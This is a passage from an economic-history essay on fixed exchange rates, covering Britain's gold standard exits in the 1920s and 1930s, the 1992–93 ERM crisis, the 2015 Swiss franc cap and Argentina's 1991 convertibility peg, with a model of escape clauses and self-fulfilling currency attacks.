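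Most of the seven unreliable peripheral countries don't fit the thesis. Argentina left gold in 1885 after loose budgets and defaulted on its foreign debt in 1890. Greece defaulted in 1893. Bordo and Schwartz blame lax fiscal policy for several of these suspensions and conclude that such countries violated the rule. They also point out that the promise was harder to keep for countries that depended on a few exports, such as Brazilian coffee or Chilean nitrate. Their estimates suggest that between 1881 and 1913, supply shocks were about 40 per cent larger outside the main industrial countries than inside them, and demand shocks, which they think mostly reflect government policy, were nearly twice as large. They warn that their method cannot cleanly separate the two kinds of shock. Still, these countries seem to have had both worse luck and looser policy.

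## Gold between the wars: the same promise without the same belief

Britain left gold during the First World War, which the pre-war rule allowed, but the rule also required it to return at the old parity. To do so, the government spent five years from 1920 pushing British prices down towards American ones. The law suspending gold payments was due to expire in 1925. *Currency Crisis and Unemployment* (Eichengreen and Jeanne, 2000) points out that extending the law would have embarrassed the government, so traders expected a return to gold and bid up the pound in advance. In April 1925 Britain went back to gold at $4.86 to the pound.

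British prices had not fallen far enough to suit the old parity. Officer estimates that at that rate they were about 10 per cent above those of Britain's competitors. The economist John Maynard Keynes put the gap at 10 to 15 per cent at the time, and later estimates are mostly between 5 and 10. With the exchange rate fixed, the gap could close only if foreign prices rose or British wages and prices fell. Keynes wrote that tight credit could bring wages down "in no other way than by the deliberate intensification of unemployment." Unemployment was already above 10 per cent when Britain returned to gold. It passed 14 per cent after the coal strike of 1926 and then stayed mostly between 9 and 12 per cent until the Depression. Economists still disagree about how much of this unemployment to blame on gold and how much on generous unemployment insurance.

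### Why fewer people believed it

When Britain returned to gold in 1821, most of the people who suffered from falling prices could not vote. By the 1920s far more people could, unions were strong, and the Labour Party had formed its first government. Before the war, ministers had left Bank rate, the interest rate at which the Bank of England lends, entirely to the Bank. In 1919 the Chancellor vetoed an increase, and increases in the early 1920s drew complaints that they deepened the trade depression. Keynes got Montagu Norman, the Bank's governor, to agree before an official committee that a higher Bank rate was supposed to work "in the direction of unemployment". Foreigners holding pounds could reasonably wonder how much unemployment a British government would accept to protect the value of their holdings.

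London's finances were also weaker. Officer reports that in 1928 the Bank's gold and dollars covered only a third of what London owed at short notice to foreign governments and central banks. The ratio had been about as low in 1913, but by 1928 the main creditors were France and the United States, and much of what London was owed was due from borrowers in weaker countries such as Germany. France resented a system built around sterling and wanted gold instead of pounds. Central banks sometimes cooperated, but not enough to convince anyone that they would always rescue one another.

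War debts added to the strain. Snowden (1931), then Chancellor, complained in *Philip Snowden's Speech to the House of Commons, 1931* that Britain had paid the United States $1,352 million on its war debt. British taxpayers were also paying about £30 million a year in interest on money Britain had lent to France, and France repaid only 40 per cent of that.

The new gold standard also tended to push prices down everywhere. Bernanke and James (1991), in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, explain that a country losing gold had to shrink its money supply or eventually run out, while a country gaining gold could simply keep it. Many central banks had to hold gold worth about 40 per cent of their liabilities. For a bank at that limit, losing £1 million of gold meant cutting its liabilities by £2.5 million. France's share of the gold held by the 24 countries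 they studied rose from 15 per cent in 1928 to 32 per cent in 1932, yet French prices fell. Britain was trying to lower its prices to match foreign prices that were also falling.

Obstfeld and Taylor (2003), in *Sovereign risk, credibility and the gold standard*, studied the London bond market and found that before 1914, being on gold cut a country's borrowing cost by up to 0.3 percentage points. In the 1920s, returning to gold at the old parity was not enough to get this reduction, and lenders treated countries that had devalued first more favourably. This fits poorly with the theory of the contingent rule, which holds that a country proves its good faith by returning at the old parity. Lenders seem to have cared more about whether a country could keep its new promise than whether it had honoured the old one.

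Still, belief in the pound did not collapse straight away. By Eichengreen and Jeanne's measure, the devaluation investors expected was only about 1 per cent at the start of 1931, no more than during earlier scares.

### The exit of September 1931

In May 1931 Austria's largest bank failed, and the panic spread to Germany. On 13 July the Darmstädter, a large German bank, failed too. The same day, newspapers published an alarming official estimate of London's short-term debts to foreigners. Germany's payment controls then froze about £70 million it owed to British banks. Over the next two and a half weeks the Bank of England lost more than £50 million of its reserves. It considered raising Bank rate on 16 July but decided against it. It raised the rate to 3.5 per cent on 23 July and to 4.5 per cent a week later, and did not raise it again until Britain was off gold.

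At the end of July a government committee forecast a budget deficit of £120 million and proposed deep cuts, above all to unemployment benefits. The Bank borrowed £50 million from the French and American central banks and spent nearly all of it within a few weeks. The Labour cabinet split over the benefit cuts and resigned. On 24 August its prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, formed a National Government that depended on Conservative votes. It borrowed another £80 million abroad and introduced an emergency budget on 10 September. Sailors in the Atlantic fleet then refused orders over pay cuts, and foreign newspapers reported a mutiny.

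Snowden told Parliament the losses for the last week: £5 million on Wednesday 16 September, £10 million on Thursday, nearly £18 million on Friday and over £10 million on Saturday, a half day. Losses over two months came to more than £200 million. The Bank still had gold, but Snowden explained that its foreign loans, due within a year, were about as large as its gold reserve. Paying out more gold would also have rewarded the people with the least confidence in the pound, at the expense of those who had stayed. On Monday 21 September Parliament suspended the Bank's duty to sell gold.

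The procedure resembled the Treasury letters of the previous century. The Bank wrote to ministers, who told it to restrict gold sales and promised to ask Parliament for an indemnity. Snowden called the suspension temporary and saw no reason why the pound should fall far or for long.

### Whether the Bank had to leave

Many people at the time could not understand why Britain had left the gold standard with Bank rate at only 4.5 per cent. Eichengreen and Jeanne attribute the decision to unemployment, which by then was above 20 per cent. Their model is close to Flood and Isard's, in which the government leaves when the unemployment it would avoid outweighs the exit cost, but it adds the response of investors. If investors see a one-in-twenty chance of a 20 per cent devaluation within the year, they want an extra percentage point of interest for holding pounds. The higher interest rate adds to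 unemployment, which makes devaluation more likely. A rise in Bank rate could therefore have backfired, because investors would have doubted that the government could sustain it.

Morrison (2016), in *Shocking intellectual austerity*, found no first-hand evidence in the archives that the Bank put unemployment ahead of gold. Norman wanted a Bank rate of 7 or 8 per cent, but he had a nervous collapse at the end of July. His deputy, Ernest Harvey, believed the budget had caused the run, so he relied on foreign loans and pressed the politicians for cuts. By September, in Morrison's account, Harvey feared Norman would come back and raise rates, and that the coming election would put opponents of gold in power. He chose to suspend the gold standard while its supporters still held office, hoping they would restore it later. He also turned down another £50 million from France.

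Morrison makes a good case that the Bank's leaders disagreed and that the exit was partly one man's decision. It is less clear that his preferred policy would have worked. Austria had raised its interest rate to 10 per cent and Germany to up to 15, and neither stayed on gold. At Friday's pace, £50 million would have lasted less than three days. Both accounts also give doubts about the voters a large role. Those doubts may have been wrong, since in October the National Government won a huge majority after promising a stable currency, and Labour lost 215 of its 267 seats.

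### What followed

Ministers had expected a disaster. In August Snowden had warned the cabinet that leaving gold would cut workers' living standards by half, and MacDonald talked about the German hyperinflation. The pound fell to $3.40 within a week and to $3.23 at its lowest, then settled between $3.40 and $3.80. The Bank raised its rate to 6 per cent when Britain left gold but had cut it to 2 per cent by July 1932, and cheap credit helped start a housing boom. Wholesale prices, which had dropped by about 16 per cent in each of 1930 and 1931, fell by only 4 per cent in 1932 and then stopped falling. Industrial output held steady in 1932, grew by about 5 per cent in 1933 and grew faster in 1934.

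The ministers had badly overestimated the exit cost. In the model from the first section, a government leaves when the pressure passes 2√c, where c is the exit cost. If c is 4 but ministers believe it is 16, they will hold on until the pressure reaches 8 instead of 4, and the country will suffer slumps it could have escaped. Morrison argues that almost nobody in power knew Britain could leave gold without runaway inflation until it had done so by accident. The discovery also ended any serious plan to return. In 1932 the authorities set up a £150 million fund to trade in the currency market, partly to keep the pound down.

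### Early leavers and holdouts

Denmark, Norway and Sweden left within days of Britain. The United States held on until the spring of 1933, when bank runs and demands for gold from home and abroad became too much for it. Belgium devalued in March 1935 to protect its banks from further withdrawals. France and the Netherlands, the core of what people called the gold bloc, lasted until the autumn of 1936. Adding up Bernanke and James's yearly growth figures gives roughly these levels of industrial output, with 1929 as 100:

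| Country | Left gold | Output in 1932 | Output in 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1931 | 91 | 126 |
| Sweden | 1931 | 89 | 122 |
| Norway | 1931 | 93 | 108 |
| Britain | 1931 | 84 | 105 |
| United States | 1933 | 54 | 76 |
| Belgium | 1935 | 69 | 82 |
| Netherlands | 1936 | 84 | 90 |
| France | 1936 | 71 | 72 |

Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, were among the first to measure the pattern. They took ten European countries and compared each one's industrial output in 1935 with the gold value of its currency, both as a percentage of the 1929 level. The line that fits best is

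output = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency

The pound had lost 41 per cent of its gold value, so the line predicts British output about 28 points above that of a country still at its old parity. The line is only a rough guide because it is based on ten countries, and it accounts for a little over half of the variation between them. But Eichengreen and Sachs found the same pattern in each of the steps through which devaluation should raise output. Countries that devalued had lower wages relative to prices, exported more and cut their interest rates further.

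Bernanke and James extended the comparison to 24 countries and followed them year by year from 1930 to 1936. Between 1932 and 1935, industrial output in countries off gold grew about seven percentage points a year faster than in countries on it. From 1931 to 1935, wholesale prices rose slightly in the countries that had left gold in 1931 and fell by about another 27 per cent in those that stayed until 1936.

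### Did holding on cause the deeper slump?

Countries did not leave gold at random, so the early leavers might have been about to recover anyway, perhaps because their banks were sounder or their governments more willing to spend.

Eichengreen and Sachs reply that devaluation came before recovery in every case, and that fast growth could hardly have forced countries off gold, since the fast-growing countries were gaining gold. They also argue that a country's attitude to gold depended mostly on its experience in the 1920s. Britain had worked hard to restore its old parity but gave it up rather easily. France had been frightened by the franc's fall between 1922 and 1926, and until 1936 neither its public nor its politicians would consider another devaluation. If countries left when they did largely because of memories of the 1920s, we can learn something about the effect of leaving from the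 date of exit. This is plausible, but those memories might also have influenced budgets and banking laws.

I find the timing more persuasive, and we can check it against the figures from Bernanke and James. The countries that left gold in 1931 did slightly worse in 1930 and 1931 than those that stayed until 1936. In 1932 output fell by about 7 per cent in the first group and about 16 per cent in the second. Britain and the Netherlands are a useful comparison because neither had a severe banking panic and their output had fallen equally far by 1932. Over the next three years British output rose by about a quarter and Dutch output by about 6 per cent. Belgian output barely grew in 1934, then rose by about 13 per cent in 1935, the year Belgium devalued.

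Other evidence is less clear. In 1933 the countries still on gold grew slightly faster than those that had left in 1931. In 1932 the money supply shrank about as much in countries off gold as in countries on it, although easier money was supposed to be the main benefit of leaving. Spain had never joined the interwar gold standard and escaped most of the deflation, but its industry declined slowly until 1933 and hardly recovered afterwards.

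Banking panics explain part of why the countries that left gold late did worse. A bank owes its depositors a fixed sum, so it can become insolvent when prices fall and its borrowers default. Bernanke and James counted the months of serious banking trouble in each country and estimated that a year of panic cut output growth by about 16 percentage points, after allowing for prices, exports, wages and interest rates. Eleven of the countries they studied had such trouble, including the United States, Belgium and France, but not Britain or Scandinavia. The deflation that came with gold helped cause the panics, and a central bank defending a parity could not lend freely to stop them.

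How a country left gold also mattered. Bernanke and James count a country as off gold once it imposed exchange controls, even if it kept its official parity. By that definition, Germany left in 1931, yet it lost another fifth of its industrial output in 1932. *Capital Controls and Recovery from the Financial Crisis of the 1930s* (Mitchener and Wandschneider, 2014) found that such controls slowed the loss of gold but brought no faster recovery than leaving gold and floating.

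I think the evidence as a whole shows that staying on gold made the slump longer, and probably deeper after 1931. It can't explain the first two years, when nearly everyone was still on gold. Most economic historians accept at least this much. *Still Fettered After All These Years* (Eichengreen 2002) describes the view that abandoning gold brought recovery as part of the closest thing the field has to a consensus.

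### Gains at other countries' expense

When Britain devalued, its goods became cheaper and its competitors lost sales. Foreigners who had trusted the pound also lost money. A contemporary survey reprinted in *After the Gold Standard, 1931-1999* reports heavy losses on sterling balances in Italy, France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Belgium's central bank promptly exchanged all its visible foreign currency for gold.

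Eichengreen and Sachs accept that the devaluations hurt other countries. In theory, a devaluation can help the neighbours if the country also creates enough new money to push down interest rates abroad, but gold should then flow out of the country. They found that the countries that devalued had gained gold. The gap of seven points a year therefore overstates how much leaving gold helped the world, because part of it reflects damage to the countries still on gold. But a government deciding alone whether to stay on gold after 1931 had to count that damage among the harms of staying.

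Countries that stayed on gold defended themselves in ways that also hurt their neighbours. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, found that these countries used tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls more than countries that had left. When every country raises tariffs, trade shrinks and nearly everyone loses. But if every country devalues against gold by the same amount, exchange rates end up unchanged, and each central bank can back more money because its gold is worth more in its own currency.

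Eichengreen and Sachs think the real fault of the devaluations was that countries made them one at a time. Each time a country left gold, investors tried to guess which would leave next, and central banks sold foreign currency for gold. The old escape clause had let a single country suspend convertibility during its own war, but did not provide for a slump that hit every country at once. Snowden told Parliament that Britain would willingly have called a conference on the distribution of gold, but that other powers had made it clear they did not want one.

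## The European exchange-rate crisis of 1992 and 1993

The countries that left gold in the 1930s did so one at a time, and each exit hurt the others. Under the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which the European Community set up in 1979, each currency had a parity against every other. The market rate could normally move up to 2.25 per cent either side of it, or 6 per cent for some newer members. A government could not change its parity alone, because every other member had to agree to the change and its size. Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993) explain in *The Unstable EMS* that the members adopted this rule to prevent competitive devaluations, and that it later became a way to discipline countries with high inflation.

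Members used this escape clause eleven times between 1979 and January 1987. Most changes were small, and the largest was an 8.5 per cent cut in the Belgian franc. Ministers had time to negotiate because many countries restricted moving money abroad. Everyone could see that the lira would eventually have to fall, but Italians could not freely move their savings to Frankfurt beforehand.

After January 1987 governments stopped realigning because they wanted the credibility of a fixed rate and had agreed to lend one another more in a crisis. The Maastricht treaty, agreed in December 1991, gave them another reason, since it would admit to the planned single currency only countries that had kept their exchange rates stable for two years without "severe tensions". Most members had also removed their capital controls by July 1990, as European law required. The rules still contained the escape clause,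 but governments now had much more to lose by using it and no longer had the controls that had let them use it in an orderly way.

### The shock from German reunification

In 1990 West Germany absorbed East Germany, which had about a quarter of its population. The government spent heavily on eastern infrastructure and unemployment benefits, and eastern households spent in expectation of higher wages. With so much extra demand, German goods had to become more expensive relative to those of Germany's neighbours. If the necessary change was 6 per cent, raising the value of the mark by that much would have achieved it over a weekend. With exchange rates fixed, either German prices had to rise 6 per cent more than French ones, or French prices had to fall while German prices stayed the same.

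The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, kept interest rates high to hold down German inflation. The other members had to keep their rates high too, or money would have flowed to Germany. When France cut its short-term rates below Germany's in October 1991, it had to reverse the cut almost at once.

Reunification met the same test as a major war under the gold standard, since everyone could see it and no member except Germany had caused it. But Germany itself was asking for the exchange-rate change. According to Eichengreen and Wyplosz, the Bundesbank apparently wanted to revalue the mark as early as 1989, and its partners repeatedly refused. France had staked its reputation on a strong franc. Britain had joined the ERM only in October 1990, mainly to bring down inflation, and argued that a lower parity would undermine that strategy.

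By 1992 unemployment was rising across Europe. On 2 June Danish voters unexpectedly rejected the Maastricht treaty, so the single currency, a large part of the reward for this austerity, might never come. The lira, the pound, the Danish krone and the French franc fell the next day. France then called its own referendum for 20 September.

### Britain's exit on 16 September 1992

Italy came under attack first. On 4 September its central bank raised its discount rate to 15 per cent, and over two days Germany spent more than $4 billion buying lire. The ERM's founding agreement promised that such support would be unlimited. But when the system began, Otmar Emminger of the Bundesbank had obtained a letter from the German government that let the Bundesbank stop intervening if it had to. Naef (2022), in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, writes that the Bundesbank invoked the letter on Saturday 12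 September and told a shocked governor of the Bank of Italy. The next day ministers lowered the lira by 7 per cent against the other currencies.

Britain had borrowed $14.5 billion in foreign currency at the start of September, and the Bank of England's dealers saw little pressure on the pound until that weekend. On Tuesday 15 September, Downing Street put the probability of a realignment at "zero". That evening, news agencies reported that the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, had said a wider realignment would have worked better. The pound fell below its floor overnight.

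By nine on Wednesday morning the Bank had spent more than £1 billion buying pounds. It normally announced interest-rate changes at 9.45, but ministers, who had promised voters affordable housing, hesitated because most British mortgage rates followed market rates. At 11 they raised the rate from 10 to 12 per cent, and at 2.15 they announced 15 per cent for the following day. Neither announcement lifted the pound off its floor. The Bank advised leaving the ERM, but ministers did not agree until late afternoon. At 7.30 that evening the Chancellor, Norman Lamont, announced Britain's withdrawal, and the 15 per cent rate never took effect. Italy left the same night, and Spain devalued by 5 per cent.

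The Bank of England sold over $22 billion in a few hours. The Herald, drawing on Treasury papers, reports sales of almost $40 billion over August and September, which took Britain's reserves from $18 billion to minus $16 billion once its foreign borrowing is counted. Official figures at the time showed a loss of only $2 billion.

In principle, a central bank can defeat any attack by raising interest rates far enough. Eichengreen and Wyplosz calculate that if investors see an even chance of a 5 per cent devaluation within ten days, they will want an annual interest rate of 85 per cent to keep holding the currency. For a nine-in-ten chance of a 10 per cent devaluation, they will want 762 per cent. A country can bear such rates for a few days. With a money-market rate of 100 per cent, a British mortgage rate of 10 per cent would average 12.8 per cent over the year if the emergency lasted two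 weeks, but 27.7 per cent if it lasted three months. Sweden, which was outside the ERM but had its own peg, raised its top overnight rate to 500 per cent in September and kept the peg. But the money it had lost did not come back, and when it lost 158 billion kronor in a week during a second attack in November, it let the krona float.

### France and the wider bands of August 1993

Speculators turned to the franc the day after Britain left the exchange-rate mechanism. By Naef's figures, the Bank of France had spent $35 billion defending the franc by 25 September, 50% more than Britain had spent on the 16th. But French voters had narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty, and the Bundesbank gave the franc practically unlimited support, which it had not given the pound. Over the next 23 trading days, the Bank of France bought back all $35 billion and made a small profit.

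Speculators returned in the summer of 1993. French inflation was lower than Germany's, but France was in a slump and investors doubted that it would keep its interest rates at German levels. On 29 July the Bundesbank disappointed them by leaving its discount rate unchanged, and they sold francs on a huge scale. That weekend ministers agreed to keep every parity but widen the bands from 2.25 per cent to 15 per cent on either side of it. Only the mark and the Dutch guilder kept the narrow band with each other.

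The new bands were so wide that they hardly constrained anyone, but they made speculation riskier. A trader who sells a currency at the floor of a narrow band can lose very little if it recovers and may gain a lot if the peg breaks. In a wide band, the currency can fall without causing a political crisis, then rise again and leave the trader with a heavy loss.

### How an attack can cause the exit it predicts

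Obstfeld identified a danger in such arrangements in 1991. Staying hurts a government more when people expect it to leave, so with the same penalty for leaving, it may either stay or leave depending on what people expect. Economists call these possible outcomes multiple equilibria.

The model from the first section shows how this works. The standing temptation k is 2, and one year in ten brings a slump of 6. The government leaves the peg when the pressure πᵉ + u + k exceeds 2√c, where πᵉ is expected inflation and c is the exit cost. We can take each thing people might expect, work out what the government would then do, and keep only the expectations that come true:

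- If people expect the government never to leave, πᵉ is 0, and the pressure is 2 in a normal year and 8 in a slump.
- If they expect it to leave only in a slump, πᵉ is 0.42, and the pressure is 2.42 or 8.42.
- If they expect it to leave every year, πᵉ is 2.6, and the pressure is 4.6 or 10.6.

With c = 4, the government leaves when the pressure exceeds 4. The first expectation, that it will not leave, is wrong because the pressure in a slump would still reach 8. The second comes true because the government leaves at 8.42 and stays at 2.42. The third also comes true because 4.6 and 10.6 both exceed 4. Before exit costs, the expected loss is about 4.4 under the second expectation and 7.6 under the third.

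In a normal year with no slump, if people trust the peg, the government's loss is 2.93 if it stays and 5.47 if it leaves (1.47 plus the exit penalty of 4), so it stays. If people expect a devaluation, they have already built it into their wages. Staying then puts so many people out of work that the loss rises to 10.58, compared with 9.29 for leaving (5.29 plus 4). The government therefore leaves, even though only people's expectations have changed.

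With c = 9, the threshold is 6. The government still leaves the peg in a slump, but in a normal year it stays even if people expect it to leave, since the pressure of 4.6 is below 6. The only remaining outcome is an exit in a slump. With c = 25, the threshold is 10. The pressure in a slump is 8, or 8.42 if people expect an exit then, and neither is enough to force one. People could not keep expecting an exit every year, because they would be wrong in nine years out of ten. The government therefore never leaves the peg, and the expected loss is 5.0, as under the unbreakable rule.

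| Exit cost c | Pressure needed to leave | Outcomes that come true | Expected loss before exit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Exit in slumps only, or exit every year | 4.41 or 7.57 |
| 9 | 6 | Exit in slumps only | 4.41 |
| 25 | 10 | No exit | 5.00 |

A moderately high exit cost therefore prevents the self-fulfilling exit while still allowing the useful one. If the public bears that cost, however, the expected loss at c = 9 rises to 5.3, which is worse than having no escape clause. At c = 4, the expected loss is then 4.8 in the good outcome and 11.6 in the bad one.

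Obstfeld's own examples use shocks of many sizes and give similar results. In one, the best clause leads to a devaluation in 13.5 per cent of periods and is better than a permanently fixed rate. The same exit cost can also lead to devaluations in 44.6 per cent of periods, which is worse than a fixed rate. Unemployment in that outcome is high even when the peg holds, because workers have bargained for wages that allow for a devaluation that doesn't come. He thinks it might be best to fix the rate irrevocably where the risk of that outcome is substantial.

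In this model, the expectations that matter belong to wage setters and change slowly. Currency traders can have the same effect within hours through interest rates, as in 1931.

### Did expectations or fundamentals break the pegs?

A speculative attack can be self-fulfilling only if it gives the government a reason to change policy that it would not otherwise have. Eichengreen and Wyplosz find such a reason in the Maastricht treaty. A country that speculators drove out of the ERM might fail the treaty's requirement of two years of exchange-rate stability. It would then have little reason to continue with austerity, so it would cut interest rates, which would prove the speculators right. Eichengreen and Wyplosz cite Britain, which halved its discount rate after leaving, under the same government and Chancellor.

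This explanation seems to fit Britain less well than its neighbours, because Britain had negotiated the right to stay out of the single currency. A simpler explanation is that once ministers had been humiliated by leaving the exchange-rate mechanism, they had nothing left to protect by keeping interest rates high. Under either explanation, the change of policy depended on the attack.

Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, defends the older view that crises come from worsening fundamentals, such as rising prices, growing debts or unemployment that voters will not tolerate for long. He accepts that, under some conditions, an attack can break a peg that was not yet certain to fail. But if investors know that the peg will fail eventually, each tries to sell before the others, so the attack comes as soon as it can succeed.

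The range he has in mind can be seen if c is 9 and the temptation k grows, perhaps because the currency becomes more overvalued each year. Until k reaches 2.7, the peg is safe in normal years whatever people expect. Between 2.7 and 5.4, it survives only if people trust it. Above 5.4, it fails every year regardless. Krugman claims that if everyone can see k heading past 5.4, the attack will come at about 2.7. (The wage-setters in this model look only one year ahead, so his argument applies to investors and not to them.) He adds that one would have to show that a similar attack could have succeeded months earlier. Showing that Britain would have stayed in the ERM that September without the attack isn't enough, because the older theory also allows for that.

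Italy's experience supports Krugman's view. Its labour costs had risen by about 20 per cent relative to its competitors' since 1988, and traders had been pricing in a fall in the lira below its band for much of the period from 1987. Speculators attacked Italy first, then Britain and Spain, where the signs of overvaluation were weaker. Britain was also in recession. When Eichengreen and Wyplosz surveyed currency traders in February 1993, 68 per cent of the 132 who replied called high German interest rates a very important cause of the crisis, and 40 per cent said the same of an overdue realignment.

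But speculators also attacked the currencies of France, Belgium, Denmark and Ireland, which had shown no serious loss of competitiveness. One-year forward rates, the prices agreed today for exchanging currencies in a year, stayed inside the band for the pound and the peseta until just before the lira's devaluation. Only 22 per cent of the traders said that, before the Danish vote, they had expected parities to change. When asked why trouble in one ERM currency made them expect it in others, 77 per cent said that markets had "tasted blood", and 53 per cent said that devaluing countries could undercut their competitors.

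Naef's daily index of pressure on the pound, which combines intervention, interest rates and the exchange rate, was unremarkable until the day before the exit. He blames Schlesinger's remarks and the government's hesitation. His statistical forecast suggests that the pressure would have been much lower without the remarks, but a forecast built on a few months of calm data can hardly predict a panic from any cause.

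France is the strongest case for self-fulfilling attacks. It joined the euro in 1999 at the same rate against the mark that speculators had attacked in 1992 and 1993, so it could evidently sustain that rate. Britain is harder to judge because high German interest rates and a recession at home had probably made the pound vulnerable for some time, although the events of one week determined when it fell. Fundamentals seem to have determined which pegs an attack could break, and expectations seem to have determined which of those pegs broke and when.

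### How Britain fared afterwards

Leaving did Britain little visible economic harm. Interest rates fell, and the government replaced the peg with an inflation target. According to Lamont (2012), the economy had passed its pre-recession peak by 1993. He has an obvious interest in this account, but OMFIF's *Six lessons from Black Wednesday for today’s central bankers* (2022) also credits the exit with a successful policy against inflation. Budd, in *Black Wednesday*, argues that the years in the ERM were necessary preparation for this success. Britain had already gone through a recession to lower inflation, so its recovery doesn't show that it should never have joined.

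Britain lost much less defending the pound than the Bank of England spent, because the country still owned the pounds the Bank had bought. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) puts the loss at £3.3 billion, measured at February 1994, or less than £60 per person in Britain. Treasury papers reported by The Independent suggest that ministers would have done better to withdraw from the Exchange Rate Mechanism as soon as the crisis began. One official thought the exit might "well be a blessing in disguise".

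The political damage was much greater. The Conservatives lost their reputation for economic competence, and OMFIF links the humiliation to the party's growing hostility to Europe and, through that, to the 2016 referendum. Ministers probably defended the peg for longer than was sensible because they feared this damage, but they still had to abandon it.

### Why officials deny an exit until the day it happens

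A government that plans to leave a peg cannot announce it in advance. If it announced a 10 per cent devaluation for next month, everyone who held the currency would sell it today at the old price, and the central bank would use up its reserves buying it and have to abandon the peg the same day. Treaties often require months of notice before a state withdraws, but advance notice of a devaluation gives traders a nearly certain profit at the central bank's expense.

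Officials can't safely stay silent either. If they deny an exit whenever they mean to stay and decline to comment when they are unsure, traders will sell at the first "no comment". Officials therefore have to give the same firm denial every day, including the last day of the peg, so traders learn almost nothing from it.

In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank capped the franc's value by promising that a euro would never cost less than 1.20 francs. Unlike Britain, it was defending its currency against buyers rather than sellers. It could create as many francs as buyers wanted, but it had to take euros in exchange, and by January 2015 the euro was falling. On 5 January the bank's chairman, Thomas Jordan, called the cap "absolutely central", as Bosley and Riecher report in *SNB Officials Eating Words Risk Long-Lasting Market Indigestion*. A week later his deputy said that it must remain the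 pillar of Swiss policy, but on 15 January the bank abolished it. In *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*, Jordan (2015) said that the cap was no longer justified, and he cut the rate on banks' deposits to −0.75 per cent to make francs less attractive.

The franc rose by nearly 30 per cent against the euro before settling about 15 per cent higher, and Swiss shares fell by more than 14 per cent in two days, according to the Taipei Times (2015). At least two currency brokers went bust overnight. Two months later, speaking for the bank in *After the minimum exchange rate*, Zurbrügg (2015) expected weaker growth and falling prices that year but no lasting deflation.

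Jordan defended his deputy's assurance in Swissinfo's *SNB president defends shock move*, saying that in such a case "the communication cannot be changed before the decision is made public." He later argued in Central Banking's *Shock end to euro floor avoided ‘enormous’ speculative attack, says SNB’s Jordan* that a hint would have forced the bank to buy enormous sums of foreign currency for no benefit. The head of the Czech central bank, which had a similar cap, had said in 2015 that nobody would want the Czech bank to surprise the market as the Swiss had. Jordan replied that the two cases were not comparable, because frightened investors all over the world buy francs.

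Some investors had doubted the assurances. A study from the Bank for International Settlements, described in Fox Business' *Swiss Franc Shock of 2015 Came as No Surprise for Some*, used option prices to estimate that traders in 2012 and again in late 2014 saw about a 50% chance that the cap would end before their options expired. After the exit, a Deutsche Bank economist told Bosley and Riecher that the Swiss National Bank's commentary "now means nothing". Jordan thought the bank would have lost more credibility by defending a cap he no longer believed in.

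## Argentina's one-to-one peg, 1991 to 2002

The Swiss National Bank could abolish its cap on the franc in a morning because the cap was only the bank's own policy. Argentina wanted a peg that officials could not abandon so easily. In March 1991 Congress passed the Convertibility Law, which fixed the currency at 10,000 australes to the dollar. Changing the rate would require another act of Congress. The following January, a new peso replaced 10,000 australes, making one peso equal to one dollar. The central bank had to sell dollars at that rate to anyone who asked, and with a small exception it could issue pesos only against foreign reserves. The law also banned contracts that adjusted automatically for inflation.

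Argentina fell into hyperinflation in 1989. In February 1991 prices were still rising by 27 per cent a month, a rate that would multiply them almost eighteenfold in a year. By May the monthly rate had fallen to 2.8 per cent. The yearly figures below come from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004).

| Year | Inflation, December to December (%) | Growth in output (%) | Public debt (% of output) |
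|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 84.0 | 10.5 | 35 |
| 1992 | 17.5 | 10.3 | 28 |
| 1993 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 31 |
| 1994 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 34 |
| 1995 | 1.6 | −2.8 | 37 |
| 1996 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 39 |
| 1997 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 38 |
| 1998 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 41 |
| 1999 | −1.8 | −3.4 | 48 |
| 2000 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 51 |
| 2001 | −1.5 | −4.4 | 62 |
| 2002 | 41.0 | −10.9 | – |

Output grew by more than a third in the first four years. Galiani, Heymann and Tommasi report in *Great Expectations and Hard Times* (2003) that private consumption rose by nearly 40 per cent between 1990 and 1994. They infer that people took their new incomes, measured in dollars, to be more or less permanent. Banks, which had rarely lent for more than a few weeks in the 1980s, began to offer long-term loans again.

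The arrangement resembled a currency board, but up to a third of the reserves could consist of the Argentine government's own dollar bonds. The central bank might therefore back 15 billion pesos with 10 billion in dollars and 5 billion in bonds whose price would fall whenever investors doubted the government. This exception let the central bank lend a little to banks in trouble.

The law set a maximum price for the dollar but no minimum, so the central bank could in time let the peso rise. Domingo Cavallo, the economy minister who introduced the law, used to insist that Argentina could leave the peg legally once the peso had become a strong international currency. The law had no escape clause for a slump or a fall in export prices.

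### The deposit run of 1995

Mexico devalued in December 1994, and investors pulled money out of the whole region. Argentine banks lost almost 20 per cent of their deposits within a few weeks, and the central bank could create very little money to lend them. The government raised value-added tax from 18 to 21 per cent, cut public wages and borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), all shortly before a presidential election. Output fell in 1995, but exports rose by 29 per cent, and within two years the economy was growing by 8 per cent.

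The IMF had been sceptical of the peg in 1991. After 1995 it praised the peg publicly, and in October 1998 its managing director said that Argentina had "a story to tell the world". But luck had helped the peg. A weak dollar kept Argentine goods cheap abroad at the time, and Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, had just cut its tariffs on them.

The government concluded that a country with such a weak lender of last resort needed unusually strong banks. *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2003) describes how it made banks keep 20 per cent of most deposits in liquid form, arranged emergency credit with foreign banks, and closed or sold weak institutions. The number of banks fell from 166 to 89 in six years, and the foreign-owned share of bank assets rose from 15 to 73 per cent. Deposits grew from 17 per cent of output at the end of 1994 to 26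 per cent at the end of 1998. By then the banks could have lost about a third of their deposits without endangering the peg.

### Why the government kept making the peg harder to leave

People believed the government would keep the peg because leaving it would be ruinous. De la Torre and colleagues argue that this gave the government a reason to make leaving even more ruinous whenever that belief weakened.

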